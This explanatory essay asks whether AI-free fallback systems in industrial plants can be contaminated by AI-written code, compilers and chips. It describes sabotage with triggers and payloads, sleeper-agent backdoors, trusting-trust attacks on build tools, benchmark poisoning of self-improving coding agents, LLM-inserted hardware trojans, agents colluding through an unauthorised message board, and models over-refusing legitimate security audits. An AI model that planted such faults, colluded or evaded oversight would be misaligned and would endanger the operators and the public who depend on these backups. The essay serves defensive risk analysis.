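# Whether AI-free backup systems are truly free of AI influence

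## What an AI-free fallback is and what could make it depend on AI

An AI-free fallback is a backup system or procedure that runs no AI and takes over when an AI system fails or its users can no longer trust it. Examples include manual controls in a factory and paper charts in a hospital. AI now helps to write software, design chips and draft manuals, so a backup that runs no AI can still contain code, circuits or instructions that AI systems produced.

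ENEOS Materials has such an arrangement at its chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, where it distils butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Until 2022, operators at one column adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes, because conventional automation could not do the job well. In January and February of that year, an AI trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error) on a simulator controlled the valves for 35 days. A year later, Yokogawa (2023), which supplied the AI, announced that the plant had formally adopted it. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Yokogawa-sponsored article, the AI has now been in routine use for more than four years. Fixed rules limit what it may do, the plant's alarms and interlocks stay active, and operators can switch it off. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant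 staff said they had not worried because "we can simply stop the AI and go back to normal DCS operation." A DCS, or distributed control system, is the conventional computer system that runs a plant's valves and pumps. The operators, who used to adjust these two valves by hand, are a further fallback if the DCS is not enough.

The supply chain of that fallback is the people, tools, parts and data that went into it. A DCS is a software product with new releases, as *Yokogawa Updates DCS, Invests In Robotic Plant Monitoring* (Dietrich, 2025) reported of Yokogawa's Centum line. Suppose a plant like this one installs a new release in 2026. Programmers wrote the source code, perhaps with an AI assistant, and a compiler translated it into instructions a processor can execute. The controllers contain chips, which engineers designed using other software, and firmware, the software stored in a device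 that starts and controls its hardware. People also wrote the procedure for taking back manual control of the column and taught the night shift to follow it.

The plant may also isolate the fallback by keeping it off outside networks. This stops a hostile AI from sending it commands while it runs, but has no effect on anything that arrived earlier inside a part or a manual. The fallback can also depend on a system that nobody thought to check. SBA Research's *The Limits to Digitalization* (2022), a set of slides from a Vienna research centre, describes the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel carrier. The attack never touched the network that controlled the pipeline, but deliveries stopped anyway, supposedly because they depended on a billing system in the office network.

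### Why people want a fallback without AI

Some of the demand for AI-free fallbacks is ordinary prudence. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) advises operators of critical infrastructure to make sure that any AI-enabled process can revert to traditional automation or manual control. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote it with eight other agencies, and the nine come from seven countries. Such fallbacks have worked in other kinds of emergency. SBA Research cites the Ukrainian power outages of 2015 and 2016, where manual control was important in restoring supply, and the aluminium producer Norsk Hydro, which kept part of its production going without digital systems after a cyberattack.

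The harder case is defection, where an AI acts against the people who rely on it. Other models could monitor it and intervene when something looks wrong, but nobody can yet verify that any model, including a monitor, is aligned, meaning that it reliably pursues what its developers intended.

Stacking such defenders helps only to the extent that they fail independently. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safeguards that each have a 0.1 chance of failing, where disaster requires all ten to fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of disaster is 0.1 to the tenth power, or one in ten billion. If they are perfectly correlated, it is 0.1, the same as with one safeguard. The paper then compares seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them. The techniques that are easiest to apply to current models, such as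 training on human ratings or on ratings from another AI, shared almost all their weaknesses. Dung and Mai call the analysis exploratory, and it rests on reasoning about how the techniques work, not new experiments.

Researchers have measured correlated error, though, and their results suggest that buying from several vendors may not prevent it. In the market experiments of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), the errors of two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than those of two weak models from the same company. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) adds that when several agents built on one model all fail on the same input, their agreement can look like reliability. AI systems can also act together on purpose. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*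 (2026) examined an incident in which OpenAI agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate a hack over several days.

A fallback without AI seems to avoid the failures that AI systems share. Maharaj (2025), in *Disaster Preparedness for AI Safety*, proposes AI-free safe zones, along with off switches and back channels between humans. *Safe fallback regulations for widely deployed AI* tentatively suggests falling back on weaker AI systems that people have more reason to trust. That might preserve more of the service, but the trusted model could have the same fault as the one it replaces. A working fallback of any kind also makes it easier to act early, because operators who know that the plant will run without its AI can switch the AI off as soon as they suspect a problem.

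### Three degrees of freedom from AI

"AI-free" can mean at least three things, each stricter than the one before.

In the mildest sense, a fallback is AI-free if no AI system runs in it and nobody consults one while using it. Even this needs checking. CISA notes that some industrial devices now come with AI built in and that some modern controllers run small predictive models, so a routine replacement part could bring AI into a panel that had none. CISA advises buyers to request a software bill of materials (a list of a product's software components) and to ask vendors how they embed AI in their products. A vendor could answer that question fully and honestly without mentioning that an AI wrote half the firmware, because the question is only about AI inside the product.

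A fallback is AI-free in origin if no AI system helped to design, build, document or maintain it, and if its operators learned their work without AI. AI-written firmware breaks this condition, and so does a single emergency procedure that an engineer drafted with a chatbot, even if the procedure is correct.

The strictest degree extends to the tools and knowledge that people used to make the fallback. An engineer might write all of a controller's code by hand but build it with a compiler that an AI has patched. The controller would ordinarily count as AI-free in origin, but Ken Thompson showed in 1984 that a compiler can insert hidden changes into the programs it builds. Those tools were made with other tools, so this requirement has no obvious stopping point. It also extends to the earlier models that influenced the AI systems involved. Developers often train one model on the outputs of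 another, a method known as distillation, and *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) notes that distillation can pass on traits that are invisible in the training data. An AI that helped write a compiler may therefore carry traits from an earlier model that its users have never heard of.

Inspecting the finished equipment can help determine whether AI runs in it. Checking the two stricter degrees depends much more on provenance, the record of who or what made each component and with which tools.

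### Four kinds of influence

Plenty of AI-written code is fine, so an AI contribution is not in itself a defect. A defect in one could arise in four ways, which raise different concerns.

The most familiar kind of AI influence is ordinary error, such as a wrong valve number in a shutdown procedure that an AI drafted. CISA warns that AI can produce plausible but false information, and advises that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial settings. People also get valve numbers wrong, and a walk-through of the procedure will catch many of these errors, whether a person or an AI made them.

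If many AI-made parts share a blind spot, the resulting mistakes are harder to catch, because the part that should reveal a mistake may contain the same one. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, measured this effect by repeating a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers independently write the same missile-launch decision program. Those programs failed together far more often than chance would explain. Ron and colleagues gave the original specification to AI coding agents, in 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and ran the 48 programs that passed a 200-case entry test on one million random inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 115 inputs, but they did so on 429. Many of these shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the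 specification.

That experiment also gives some reason not to be alarmed, because human programmers showed the same weakness forty years ago and redundancy still helped. Taking the majority answer of three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. With AI, though, a blind spot may spread further than it did among human programmers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers choose identical wrong answers more often than chance predicts. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that when similar models write, defend and test software, a flaw outside their usual patterns can escape all three stages. A controller, its test suite and its manual could all contain the same misreading of the specification, even if they came from three suppliers.

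Sabotage by an AI means the AI deliberately plants a fault. Such a fault typically has a trigger, the condition that activates it, and a payload, what it does once activated. For example, firmware might work correctly for years until a particular pattern of sensor readings (the trigger) makes it stop closing a valve on command (the payload). Dung and Mai discuss a related worry about AI systems in general, that a sufficiently capable one might pretend to share human goals until humans can no longer stop it. There is tentative experimental evidence of such pretence, but no public record of an AI sabotaging a fallback.

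The fourth possibility is sabotage by a person who has corrupted the AI, for instance by tampering with its training data so that it writes a weakness into certain programs. The AI has no plan of its own in this case. Hubinger and colleagues, whose work Dung and Mai summarise, demonstrated part of this route in 2024 by training a model to misbehave only when its prompt contained a specific trigger. Standard alignment training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Disabling a control panel this way would take several more steps, and the saboteur's trigger might be something unrelated to AI defection, such as a date or a command that the saboteur sends.

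### The failure rate that matters

The risk is what engineers call a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables two systems that were supposed to fail independently. Nuclear regulators have worried about this for digital controls in particular, because a design defect can go unnoticed in software that redundant systems share. *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, guides reviewers in evaluating defences against such failures. The industry has traditionally responded by installing independent and diverse control systems, according to NEI (2023), the American nuclear trade association. With an AI-free fallback, the common cause would be the AI that runs the main system, because that AI or a closely related one helped to make the backup.

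This changes which number a planner should want. A fallback has an ordinary failure rate, p, the chance that it does not work when somebody turns to it on an average day. Batteries go flat and operators forget steps. But the fallback exists for the day when the AI has defected, so the relevant figure is q, the chance that it fails *given that* defection. It can fail on that day in two ways. Contamination from the AI disables it, with probability c. Or contamination does not disable it, with probability 1 − c, and it then fails for ordinary reasons at the usual rate p. Adding the two gives:

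q = c + (1 − c)p

If p = 0.01 and c = 0.1, then q = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109. A backup that fails once in 100 times on ordinary days would fail about 11 times in 100 when the AI has defected. If, again for illustration, the chance of defection over the plant's lifetime is one in 100, a planner who multiplies that by p gets a one in 10,000 chance of losing both systems. Multiplying by q instead gives about one in 900.

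The values are invented, and there is no history of AI defections from which to estimate c. The formula still shows which of the two quantities deserves attention:

| Chance that contamination disables the fallback (c) | q if p = 0.01 | q if p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.011 |
| 0.1 | 0.109 | 0.101 |
| 0.5 | 0.505 | 0.501 |

With c at 0.1, making the fallback ten times as reliable in ordinary use lowers q only from 0.109 to 0.101. The quantity c is only the chance that contamination actually disables the fallback after defection, so it can be close to zero even where AI wrote much of the code. Its value depends on what a planted fault would need in order to work. The formula also assumes that ordinary failures are no more common after a defection than before. That may be optimistic, since a hostile AI could defect when ordinary failures are most likely.

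Routine tests measure only p. In a typical drill, staff switch to the fallback on a scheduled afternoon, while the AI is behaving normally, to see whether the column stays stable. These drills find flat batteries and wrong valve numbers, including numbers that an AI got wrong. If 300 drills in a row succeed, the plant can be about 95% confident that p is no higher than 0.01, because a fallback with that failure rate would pass all 300 only about 5% of the time. At one drill a month, this takes 25 years. Even then, a fallback with c = 0 and one with c = 0.1 could have identical records, because none of the drills took place after a defection.

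## Compilers and build tools that pass on hidden changes

Reviewers normally read a program's source code, not the binary that the compiler and other build tools produce from it. In a trusting-trust attack, a compiler or other build tool that someone has tampered with adds a fault after the review and adds the same fault to the next version of itself. If an AI altered such a tool once, the change could reach a fallback that people built years later, after they had stopped using AI.

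### The idea in a 1974 security review

Karger and Schell, two US Air Force officers, reported in *Multics Security Evaluation Vulnerability Analysis* (1974) that they had broken into Multics, an operating system that Honeywell sold. They also considered how an intruder could keep access after the owners had fixed the original weakness. The intruder could install a trap door, a hidden change that lets them back in. The binary was the best place to hide it because programmers reading the source would see nothing wrong, but recompiling the module from source would erase it.

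They ran into this problem after planting a trap door in one module of the Multics system at MIT. They learned that a coming update would recompile that module, so they moved the trap door to another. After hearing about the work in 1973, Honeywell recompiled the second module to keep the trap door from reaching other sites.

Karger and Schell pointed out that a trap door in the compiler would survive even if the owners recompiled the entire system. Most of the privileged core of Multics was written in a language called PL/1. A corrupted PL/1 compiler could detect when it was compiling part of that core and add a trap door to the binary. The compiler was also written in PL/1, so it could do the same whenever it compiled a new copy of itself. The two officers did not build such a compiler. They guessed that it would cost perhaps five times as much as their other attacks, which had taken 257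 working hours in all. They thought even several hundred times as much would be a small sum for a foreign agent.

### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, built a compiler that passes on hidden changes, an idea he had read about in an Air Force document he could no longer trace. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) explains the compiler in three steps.

He began with the puzzle of writing a program that prints an exact copy of its own source code. The usual solution stores the program's text inside the program as data, with a gap where the data itself belongs. When the program runs, it prints the text and fills the gap with a copy of the same text. Such a program can carry any amount of extra material and will copy that too.

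A compiler can contain information that is missing from its source. C programmers write `\v` for the vertical tab, character number 11. To add this notation to a C compiler, a programmer first adds a line to the compiler's source stating that `\v` means 11, and compiles it. The new compiler accepts `\v`, so the programmer can now replace the 11 in the source with `\v`. After that, the source defines `\v` only in terms of itself. The number 11 exists only in the binary, and each compiler passes it on to the next one it builds. This is a harmless and convenient way to write a compiler.

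Finally, Thompson changed the C compiler so that, whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a second password that would work for any user. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have noticed this change, so he added another. When the compiler compiled a compiler, this second change used the self-copying trick to insert both changes into the result. After compiling the altered source once and installing the resulting binary, he could delete both changes from the source, and every compiler built from the clean source would still contain them.

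Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He used the compiler as an example but said he could have chosen other programs that handle code, including a processor's microcode. The lower the level, the harder such a change would be to detect.

Few people had seen the code until 2023, when Thompson remarked in a talk that nobody had ever asked him for it. Cox (2023), in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler*, describes asking for it and running it on an emulator of 1970s Unix. The program was written by June 1975 and is 99 lines long, plus a 20-line script. It finds its targets by searching for particular lines of text. Cox installed the altered compiler, rebuilt the compiler and the login program from clean source, and logged in as the system administrator with the secret password. The altered compiler was 12,918 bytes long and the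 clean one 10,724, so anyone who knew the right size could have noticed the difference.

In the one release that Cox describes, the compiler's size did reveal the hidden change. Thompson let another group at Bell Labs take a copy of the altered compiler, and the change spread to their login program. An early version had a bug that added a byte each time the compiler compiled itself, and the group noticed the growth. They eventually stopped the change from copying itself and ended up with a clean compiler, though Thompson says they never found out what had been wrong with the old one.

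Even without the bug, the attack would have had a weakness. The compiler looked for particular lines, so a maintainer who rewrote them for an unrelated reason would have stopped the change from spreading, probably without learning that it existed. Compilers get rewritten a good deal over a few decades, so an attacker who wants a hidden change to last that long has to predict how the source will change or find another way to recognise the target.

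### The same attack in an ordinary build tool

Malka, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation*, avoided that weakness by leaving the compiler unchanged. They attacked NixOS, a version of Linux whose builders start from a bootstrap seed of about twenty ready-made programs, including a compiler. The builders use the seed to compile a new set of tools from source, then use those tools to compile further ones, until the final set no longer refers to the seed.

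The researchers altered only one program in the seed, GNU strip. This small utility removes leftover information, such as the names of a program's internal parts, from finished binaries. It never reads or writes source code.

A tool has to meet three conditions to carry the attack:

- The builders rely on a ready-made copy of the tool before they build it from source.
- An existing copy of the tool modifies the newly built copy.
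- The modified copy goes on to do the same job in later builds.

GNU strip meets all of them. A ready-made copy comes with the seed, and NixOS runs strip by default on every program after compiling it. One of those programs is the next version of strip, which takes over at a later stage. So the altered copy added hidden code to its successor right after compilation, and the successor did the same to the next copy. The last strip in the chain then added the code to ordinary programs as it processed them. The source code and build instructions were clean throughout.

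To measure how far the change spread, Malka and colleagues built the complete NixOS graphical installer, which contains 1,199 packages. Their hidden code only printed a message when a program started. Of the 3,791 programs that they could start from a command line, 3,790 printed it. Firefox was the exception because its build instructions skip strip.

The whole installer built without errors. The researchers also ran the NixOS functional tests, which start a full virtual machine and do ordinary work in it, such as using desktop applications or installing the system from scratch, and none failed. The researchers had written the hidden code to stay silent during builds and then let each program run normally. Tests of this kind mainly check that a program does what it should, and are much worse at detecting whether it also does something else.

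The hidden code checks the file name of the program that carries it. If that name is strip, the code copies itself into any suitable program that strip processes, including the next strip. It doesn't use source code, so rewriting strip's source does not stop it. Because it works on finished binaries, it affects programs in any language, whereas Thompson's compiler could affect only programs in the language it compiled.

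However, Malka and colleagues examined nearly forty utilities that NixOS uses in its builds and found only one besides strip, patchelf, that clearly meets all three conditions. `install` and `cp`, which copy finished files into place, might also work, depending on how a package is installed. Tools that edit source text or unpack archives would not, because they do not normally rewrite finished programs. So a defender has fairly few tools to worry about, at least on NixOS.

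The experiment also assumed that an attacker had already replaced a program in the seed. The paper suggests ways of doing that, such as breaking into the computer that publishes the seed or persuading maintainers to accept a new one, but the experiment did not test any of them. The prototype handles only certain Linux programs on one family of processors, so it would not work unchanged on a typical industrial controller. Other Linux distributions may not run strip by default. The prototype was also deliberately easy to find. A real attacker could let the change pass silently from one build of strip to the next for years, and add it to other programs only on reaching the intended target. Rebuilding everything from the same seed would not expose the change, because the altered strip would do the same thing again.

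Attackers have interfered with real builds. In the SolarWinds compromise, which Malka and colleagues cite, an implant waited for the compiler to start and then rewrote a source file. But it did not copy itself into later build tools. Cox argues that nobody needs Thompson's method because there are far easier ways to attack a software supply chain.

That is probably right for most attackers, who can look for another way in if somebody closes the first. Self-copying is mainly useful to an attacker who expects to lose access permanently. An AI that wanted to disable a fallback might well expect this, because its users might bar it from working on the fallback at any time. So the rarity of the attack among human criminals is only weak evidence about whether a hostile AI would choose it. Such an AI would still need access to a suitable tool, and in the experiments of Thompson and of Malka and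 colleagues, people planned and planted every change.

### When an AI helps with every build

An AI that helps write each new release has less need for any of this. It can write the same weakness into the source code every time, and if a reviewer removes the weakness, the AI can try again in the next release. It also does not depend on a fixed line of text or a file name. A model that can read code could presumably still recognise a valve controller after a rewrite that would have defeated Thompson's text search.

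People can find a weakness that an AI writes into the source code, and it is easier to get rid of than a change made by a build tool. Suppose the maker of a plant's control system bans AI from its programming in 2028. If an AI had been writing weaknesses into the source code, no new ones would appear after the ban, although the old ones would remain until somebody found them or replaced the code. If the AI had instead altered a build tool on the company's servers, a release from 2030 could still contain the hidden change, even if people had written every line of its source code.

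A coding agent (an AI that writes and runs code with little supervision) that produces new versions of itself falls between these two cases. Like a compiler, it helps to build its own successor, and a fault in one version may carry over to the next. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) tested whether an outsider could corrupt such an agent. They report that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, already writes much of its own later versions, with human review.

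The experiment used three agents that other researchers had published: the Darwin Gödel Machine, the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) and Hyperagents. Each agent works through a set of test tasks, called a benchmark, and then edits itself to try to improve its score. These edits change the scaffolding, meaning the instructions and software tools that surround the language model, but not the model itself. The attacker could supply the benchmark but could not touch the agent.

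In the benchmark, agents wrote short programs that fetch data from a website. Such a program normally checks the site's certificate first, so that an impostor can't pose as the site. In the poisoned version, every test server had a certificate that would fail this check, so only programs that skipped it could pass the benchmark. After the agents had edited themselves for several rounds, Roesner and Kohno gave them ten ordinary tasks, three times each, involving public sites with valid certificates. A contaminated agent would skip the check on these tasks too, although it had no reason to.

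In each of the five runs that used the poisoned benchmark, the agents that SICA and Hyperagents evolved skipped the check in all 30 programs. Agents that had evolved on a clean version of the benchmark never skipped it. The behavior carried over to larger tasks in which fetching data was incidental, such as installing a package or looking up a city's coordinates. In those tasks, contaminated versions of the three agents skipped the check in at least 10 of 15 programs.

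For example, one of SICA's new instructions told the agent to skip the check for a particular kind of certificate that the test servers used. This was reasonable for those servers, but the agent then applied the instruction to everything. As a safeguard, SICA already had three AI reviewers that examine each proposed edit, but they let the instruction through, treating it as a way to improve the score. In one run, the agent flagged the instruction as bad for security and proposed a correction, but the correction never took effect. When the researchers added a reviewer whose only job was security, it also approved the first edit but blocked the next.

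Roesner and Kohno then removed the poisoned benchmark and let one contaminated version of each agent continue to evolve on other benchmarks. They did not retrain or otherwise change the models. The table shows how many programs out of 30 still skipped the check.

| Agent and model | Before further evolution | After a clean benchmark | After a general security benchmark | After a benchmark made to undo the damage |
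|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine (modified), Qwen3.5-397B | 30 | 28 | 27 | 8 |
| SICA, Qwen3.5-397B | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Hyperagents, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |

The clean benchmark had almost no effect, because the agent never lost points for skipping the check. The general security benchmark did little better, even with an added task about certificates. Only the benchmark that targeted this fault made a large difference, and a defender would have to know about the fault already to design one. Even then, only Hyperagents deleted the bad instruction entirely. SICA kept a weaker form of it, and the Darwin Gödel Machine added a safe tool alongside the unsafe one.

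The attack failed in several other cases. The original Darwin Gödel Machine has instructions to look for general improvements rather than fixes for particular tasks, and in early trials it never produced the kind of tool the attack needed. The researchers had to rewrite those instructions, which a real attacker in their scenario could not have done. Even on the modified version, the attack worked only with Qwen3.5-397B. A smaller model, gpt-oss-120b, created an unsafe tool in one of its two runs but never used it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading model in late 2025, created tools that were safe by default, although the attack worked on the same model inside SICA or Hyperagents. The details of the scaffolding seem to matter as much as the model, though there were too few experiments to separate their effects.

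Roesner and Kohno also tried to teach the agents a true backdoor, in which a program hands over sensitive data when it receives a keyword. This test matters more for fallbacks because such a backdoor is much closer to a trigger and payload than a skipped certificate check is. The attempt mostly failed, and the models tended to treat the backdoor as a peculiarity of the test tasks. The faults that spread were familiar bad habits from ordinary programming, such as the skipped certificate check. Another was skipping the check on a digital signature, which the three agents did in 43, 15 and 35 of 48 programs. This contamination is easier to find than Thompson's if somebody looks, because code scanners can catch flaws as blatant as the certificate one and the instructions behind them were in plain text.

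### A compiler written by AI agents

AI systems can also write the compiler itself. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published in early 2026 by the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini, describes giving this job to 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6. The agents worked for two weeks without internet access and produced 100,000 lines of Rust code, at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler can build a working Linux system for three processor families, and it passes 99% of most compiler test suites.

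For the hardest part, compiling the Linux kernel, Carlini used the established compiler GCC as a reference. His test program compiled most of the files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. If the result did not run, the fault was probably in that selection, and the agents could narrow it down by recompiling some of those files with GCC. The agents therefore judged their compiler mainly by whether its output worked alongside GCC's.

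The compiler also depended on GCC more directly, calling it for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors. Its own assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished program, were still faulty. Carlini did not consider the compiler a drop-in replacement for a standard one. These were the limits of a model from early 2026, and he expected the project to show what later models would do reliably.

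Even a corrupted version of this compiler could not carry out Thompson's attack by itself. It compiles C, but the agents wrote it in Rust, so it never compiles its own successor. It could still add a hidden change to the C programs it builds. To get the change into later versions of the compiler, an attacker would need to corrupt the Rust compiler or leave the change in the source. The second route deserves more attention because AI agents maintain that source, and a human reviewer would have 100,000 lines to read. Carlini, who used to test software for security holes, called programmers deploying software they had never personally verified a real concern.

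So far, outside checks have been about quality. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026), who created the widely used LLVM compiler tools, reviewed the code. He judged it a competent textbook design, but found that the agents had made several choices to pass the tests, and he doubted that it would work well far beyond them. He also thought it drew heavily on GCC and LLVM, which must have been in Claude's training data. This matters to anyone who wants a second, independent compiler to check the first one against.

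The compiler-testing researcher John Regehr tested the compiler on randomly generated programs. After he had fixed 11 bugs, two overnight runs with different generators, each of about 200,000 programs, found none that it compiled wrongly. This is good evidence that ordinary errors are rare. If the compiler got one in 60,000 such programs wrong, a run of 200,000 would reveal the problem about 96% of the time.

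Random tests are almost useless against a deliberate trigger, though. The trap door that Karger and Schell planted in Multics responded only to a 72-bit password, so that nobody would set it off by accident. Suppose a compiler misbehaved only when a program contained one particular 72-bit value. If 200,000 test programs each contained a hundred random 72-bit values, the chance that any of them would set it off would be about one in 240 trillion.

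## Hidden changes in chips designed with AI tools

Engineers describe a chip's logic in register-transfer level (RTL) code, which is similar to source code, and software turns it into a pattern of transistors and wires for a factory to make. Someone could add a hidden change at almost any step, and it would stay in the chip permanently. Even if a plant reinstalled all the software on a controller from clean copies, the change would still be in the processor. A deliberate change of this kind is called a hardware trojan.

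### From specification to finished chip

Chip design starts with a specification of what the chip must do. For a chip in a valve controller, it might require the valve to close within ten milliseconds of a shutdown signal. Engineers write RTL code to meet the specification and often buy ready-made blocks of RTL for standard jobs such as serial communication. Other engineers verify the code, mostly by simulating it. They track coverage, the share of the code and its conditions that their tests have exercised.

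Synthesis software then converts the RTL into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. Layout software places each gate on the chip and routes the wires. After a last round of checks, the design company sends the layout to a factory, a step called tape-out. The factory uses a set of masks, which work like stencils, to print the chip layer by layer. It also adds traces of other elements, called dopants, that determine how each transistor conducts. Finally, it tests the chips for manufacturing defects.

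AI has been part of this process for some years. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design*, Synopsys released a reinforcement-learning tool in 2020 that searches for faster, smaller or lower-power versions of a design, and added a chat assistant in 2023. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens dominate the market for chip design software, and in 2026 all three announced AI agents that carry out long stretches of the work on their own.

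Cadence (2026) calls its agent a "fully autonomous virtual engineer". The company says the agent can interpret a specification, write RTL, plan verification, run simulations and fix the faults it finds, and that it cuts a typical five-week round of verification to less than a day. Synopsys (2026) announced an agent that runs the whole verification process, from planning tests to tracing the causes of failures. The company claims this produces verified RTL up to 50 times faster than before, with 20% more coverage. Siemens (2026) announced agents that cover synthesis, verification, layout, the final checks and the circuitry that makes a finished chip testable. Synopsys also has agents for manufacturing work, according to EE World's *AI agents automate silicon-to-systems engineering workflows*.

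An example in Siemens' *Self-verifying, long-running EDA AI agents that engineers can trust* shows how little supervision the company has in mind. An engineer asks an agent to measure and describe the standard gates that other software will use to design chips, and to fix any problems that come up. The engineer adds, "I am going to bed and will not be available to answer any questions." The design software relies on these descriptions for each gate's speed and power use, so a mistake in one could affect every chip that uses the gate.

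These are all vendors' claims. Burke (2026) wrote in *Synopsys, Cadence, and Siemens Take Agentic Chip Design Autonomous at DAC* that hardware engineers treat such labels of autonomy as marketing until somebody proves them, and he listed audited baselines for the 50-fold figure among the things to watch for. His firm does business with many technology companies, including some of those he discusses. When the companies made their announcements, customers were still evaluating the Synopsys agents, and Cadence planned early access for the second half of 2026. The chips in a controller that a plant installs this year therefore probably predate the autonomous agents, though they may not predate AI-assisted layout.

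That will change as new chips reach the market. Electronics360's *ChipAgents garners 120 chip deployments for Agentic AI* (2026) reported that more than 120 semiconductor companies, including MediaTek and Micron, already use one startup's design and verification agents. OpenAI says its own models did much to design and optimise its first custom chip, Jalapeño, which took nine months from initial design to tape-out. At the end of September 2026, OpenAI agreed with Synopsys to build a model that operates Synopsys's tools directly. Under the plan, according to Tom's Hardware, engineers will set objectives, and agents will run the tools, interpret the results and change the design until it is ready for review.

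Ordinary error is the more immediate concern. Lee Harrison of Siemens told a Finnish audience that the company had already seen AI cause errors in design projects, according to ETN's *Tekoäly tuli piirisuunnitteluun kuin tilauksesta*. People also make many errors. In a 2026 industry survey cited in WFTV's *AI agents take on coordination work in chip development*, only 5% of respondents got a chip into production without an extra round of manufacturing, down from 14.4% in 2024. This suggests that chip companies often find problems only after paying to manufacture a chip. The scientist who leads the survey warned against blaming the decline on any single cause, so it is not evidence that AI made chips worse.

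### Three trojans that researchers designed

Well before the current AI tools existed, researchers showed that a trojan can be very small. In the three best-known demonstrations, they changed a chip at different stages and hid the change in different ways.

In *Designing and Implementing Malicious Hardware* (2008), King, Tucek and colleagues altered the design code of an open-source processor. They added 1,341 gates to a processor of about 1.8 million, an increase of less than 0.1%. They ran the result on a programmable chip, whose circuit can be changed after manufacture, and started Linux on it. When a network message containing a particular sequence of bytes arrived, the added circuit loaded a small program from the message and ran it in a mode hidden from the operating system. That program changed the login check so that a secret password gave full control of the machine. This is much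 the same payload as Thompson's, but nobody could have found it by examining the software or removed it by recompiling everything.

The trojan stayed hidden because the chip behaved normally until those bytes arrived, and a tester would be very unlikely to send them by chance. An isolated controller would not receive the message, but a trigger does not have to come over a network. The researchers also made the added circuit general-purpose, so an attacker could decide what it would do long after the chip left the factory.

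In *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*, Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2013) changed the dopants in a design's existing transistors so that certain gates always produced the same output. They added no circuitry and left the wiring and the visible outline of every transistor unchanged.

One of their targets was a random number generator based on Intel's, of the kind used to produce encryption keys, which should deliver 128 unpredictable bits. With the altered transistors, an attacker could leave only 32 of those bits unpredictable, reducing the possible outputs to about 4.3 billion, few enough for a computer to search. The output still passed a standard set of statistical tests for randomness. The generator also has a built-in self-test that compares a short checksum with the expected value, so the researchers picked constants that gave the right checksum. They tested this in simulation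 and did not make the chip.

This trojan has no trigger and is active from the first day. It works well against a random number generator, because nobody can see the fault by looking at the output. A valve controller with a permanently stuck gate would probably fail its first drill, so the technique threatens encryption more than the basic functions of a backup system. It is also easier to detect than it first appeared. *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (Sugawara, Suzuki et al., 2014) showed that an electron microscope can tell the dopants apart, though this takes some extra measurements.

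The third demonstration did produce a physical chip. In *A2: Analog Malicious Hardware*, Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016) played the role of someone at the factory who adds something to the empty space between the gates of a finished layout. They added a capacitor, which stores electric charge, next to a wire inside a processor. Each time the wire switched between 0 and 1, the capacitor gained a little charge, which then slowly leaked away. In normal use the capacitor never filled, but if a program made the wire switch fast enough for long enough, it filled and flipped the bit that decides whether a program has full control of the processor.

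The attack needs as little as one added gate. An ordinary digital trigger needs a counter, which takes up space and appears in any digital description of the circuit. This attack uses the charge to count events instead. The researchers had the chip made and found that the attack worked and that a varied set of ordinary test programs never triggered it.

Of these three, only King's trojan was in the design code. The other two involve a dishonest factory altering an honest design, traditionally the main concern in hardware security research. AI design agents raise the opposite concern, because they work on the RTL and the layout before the design reaches the factory.

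### Language models and trojans

An attacker used to need expertise to write a trojan like King's. *LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems* (Knechtel, Sinanoglu and Karri, 2026) reviews several dozen studies of language models in chip design, including one of an international contest in which people with very little hardware experience used AI agents to insert serious trojans. In *TrojanGYM* (Sreekumar, Wang and colleagues, 2026), language models inserted working trojans in the RTL of four fairly small designs, and AI-based detectors missed up to 68.75% of them. The researchers used GPT-4 for part of the work because they expected GPT-5 to refuse. But refusals are an uneven defence. In tests described by Knechtel and colleagues, models refused legitimate security audits that mentioned trojans but complied with harmful requests that were worded more innocently.

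In those studies, the models produced trojans because people asked for them. A more worrying case for a fallback is a model that adds a trojan when an engineer asks for an ordinary circuit. No study here found a model doing this on its own, but researchers have trained models to do it.

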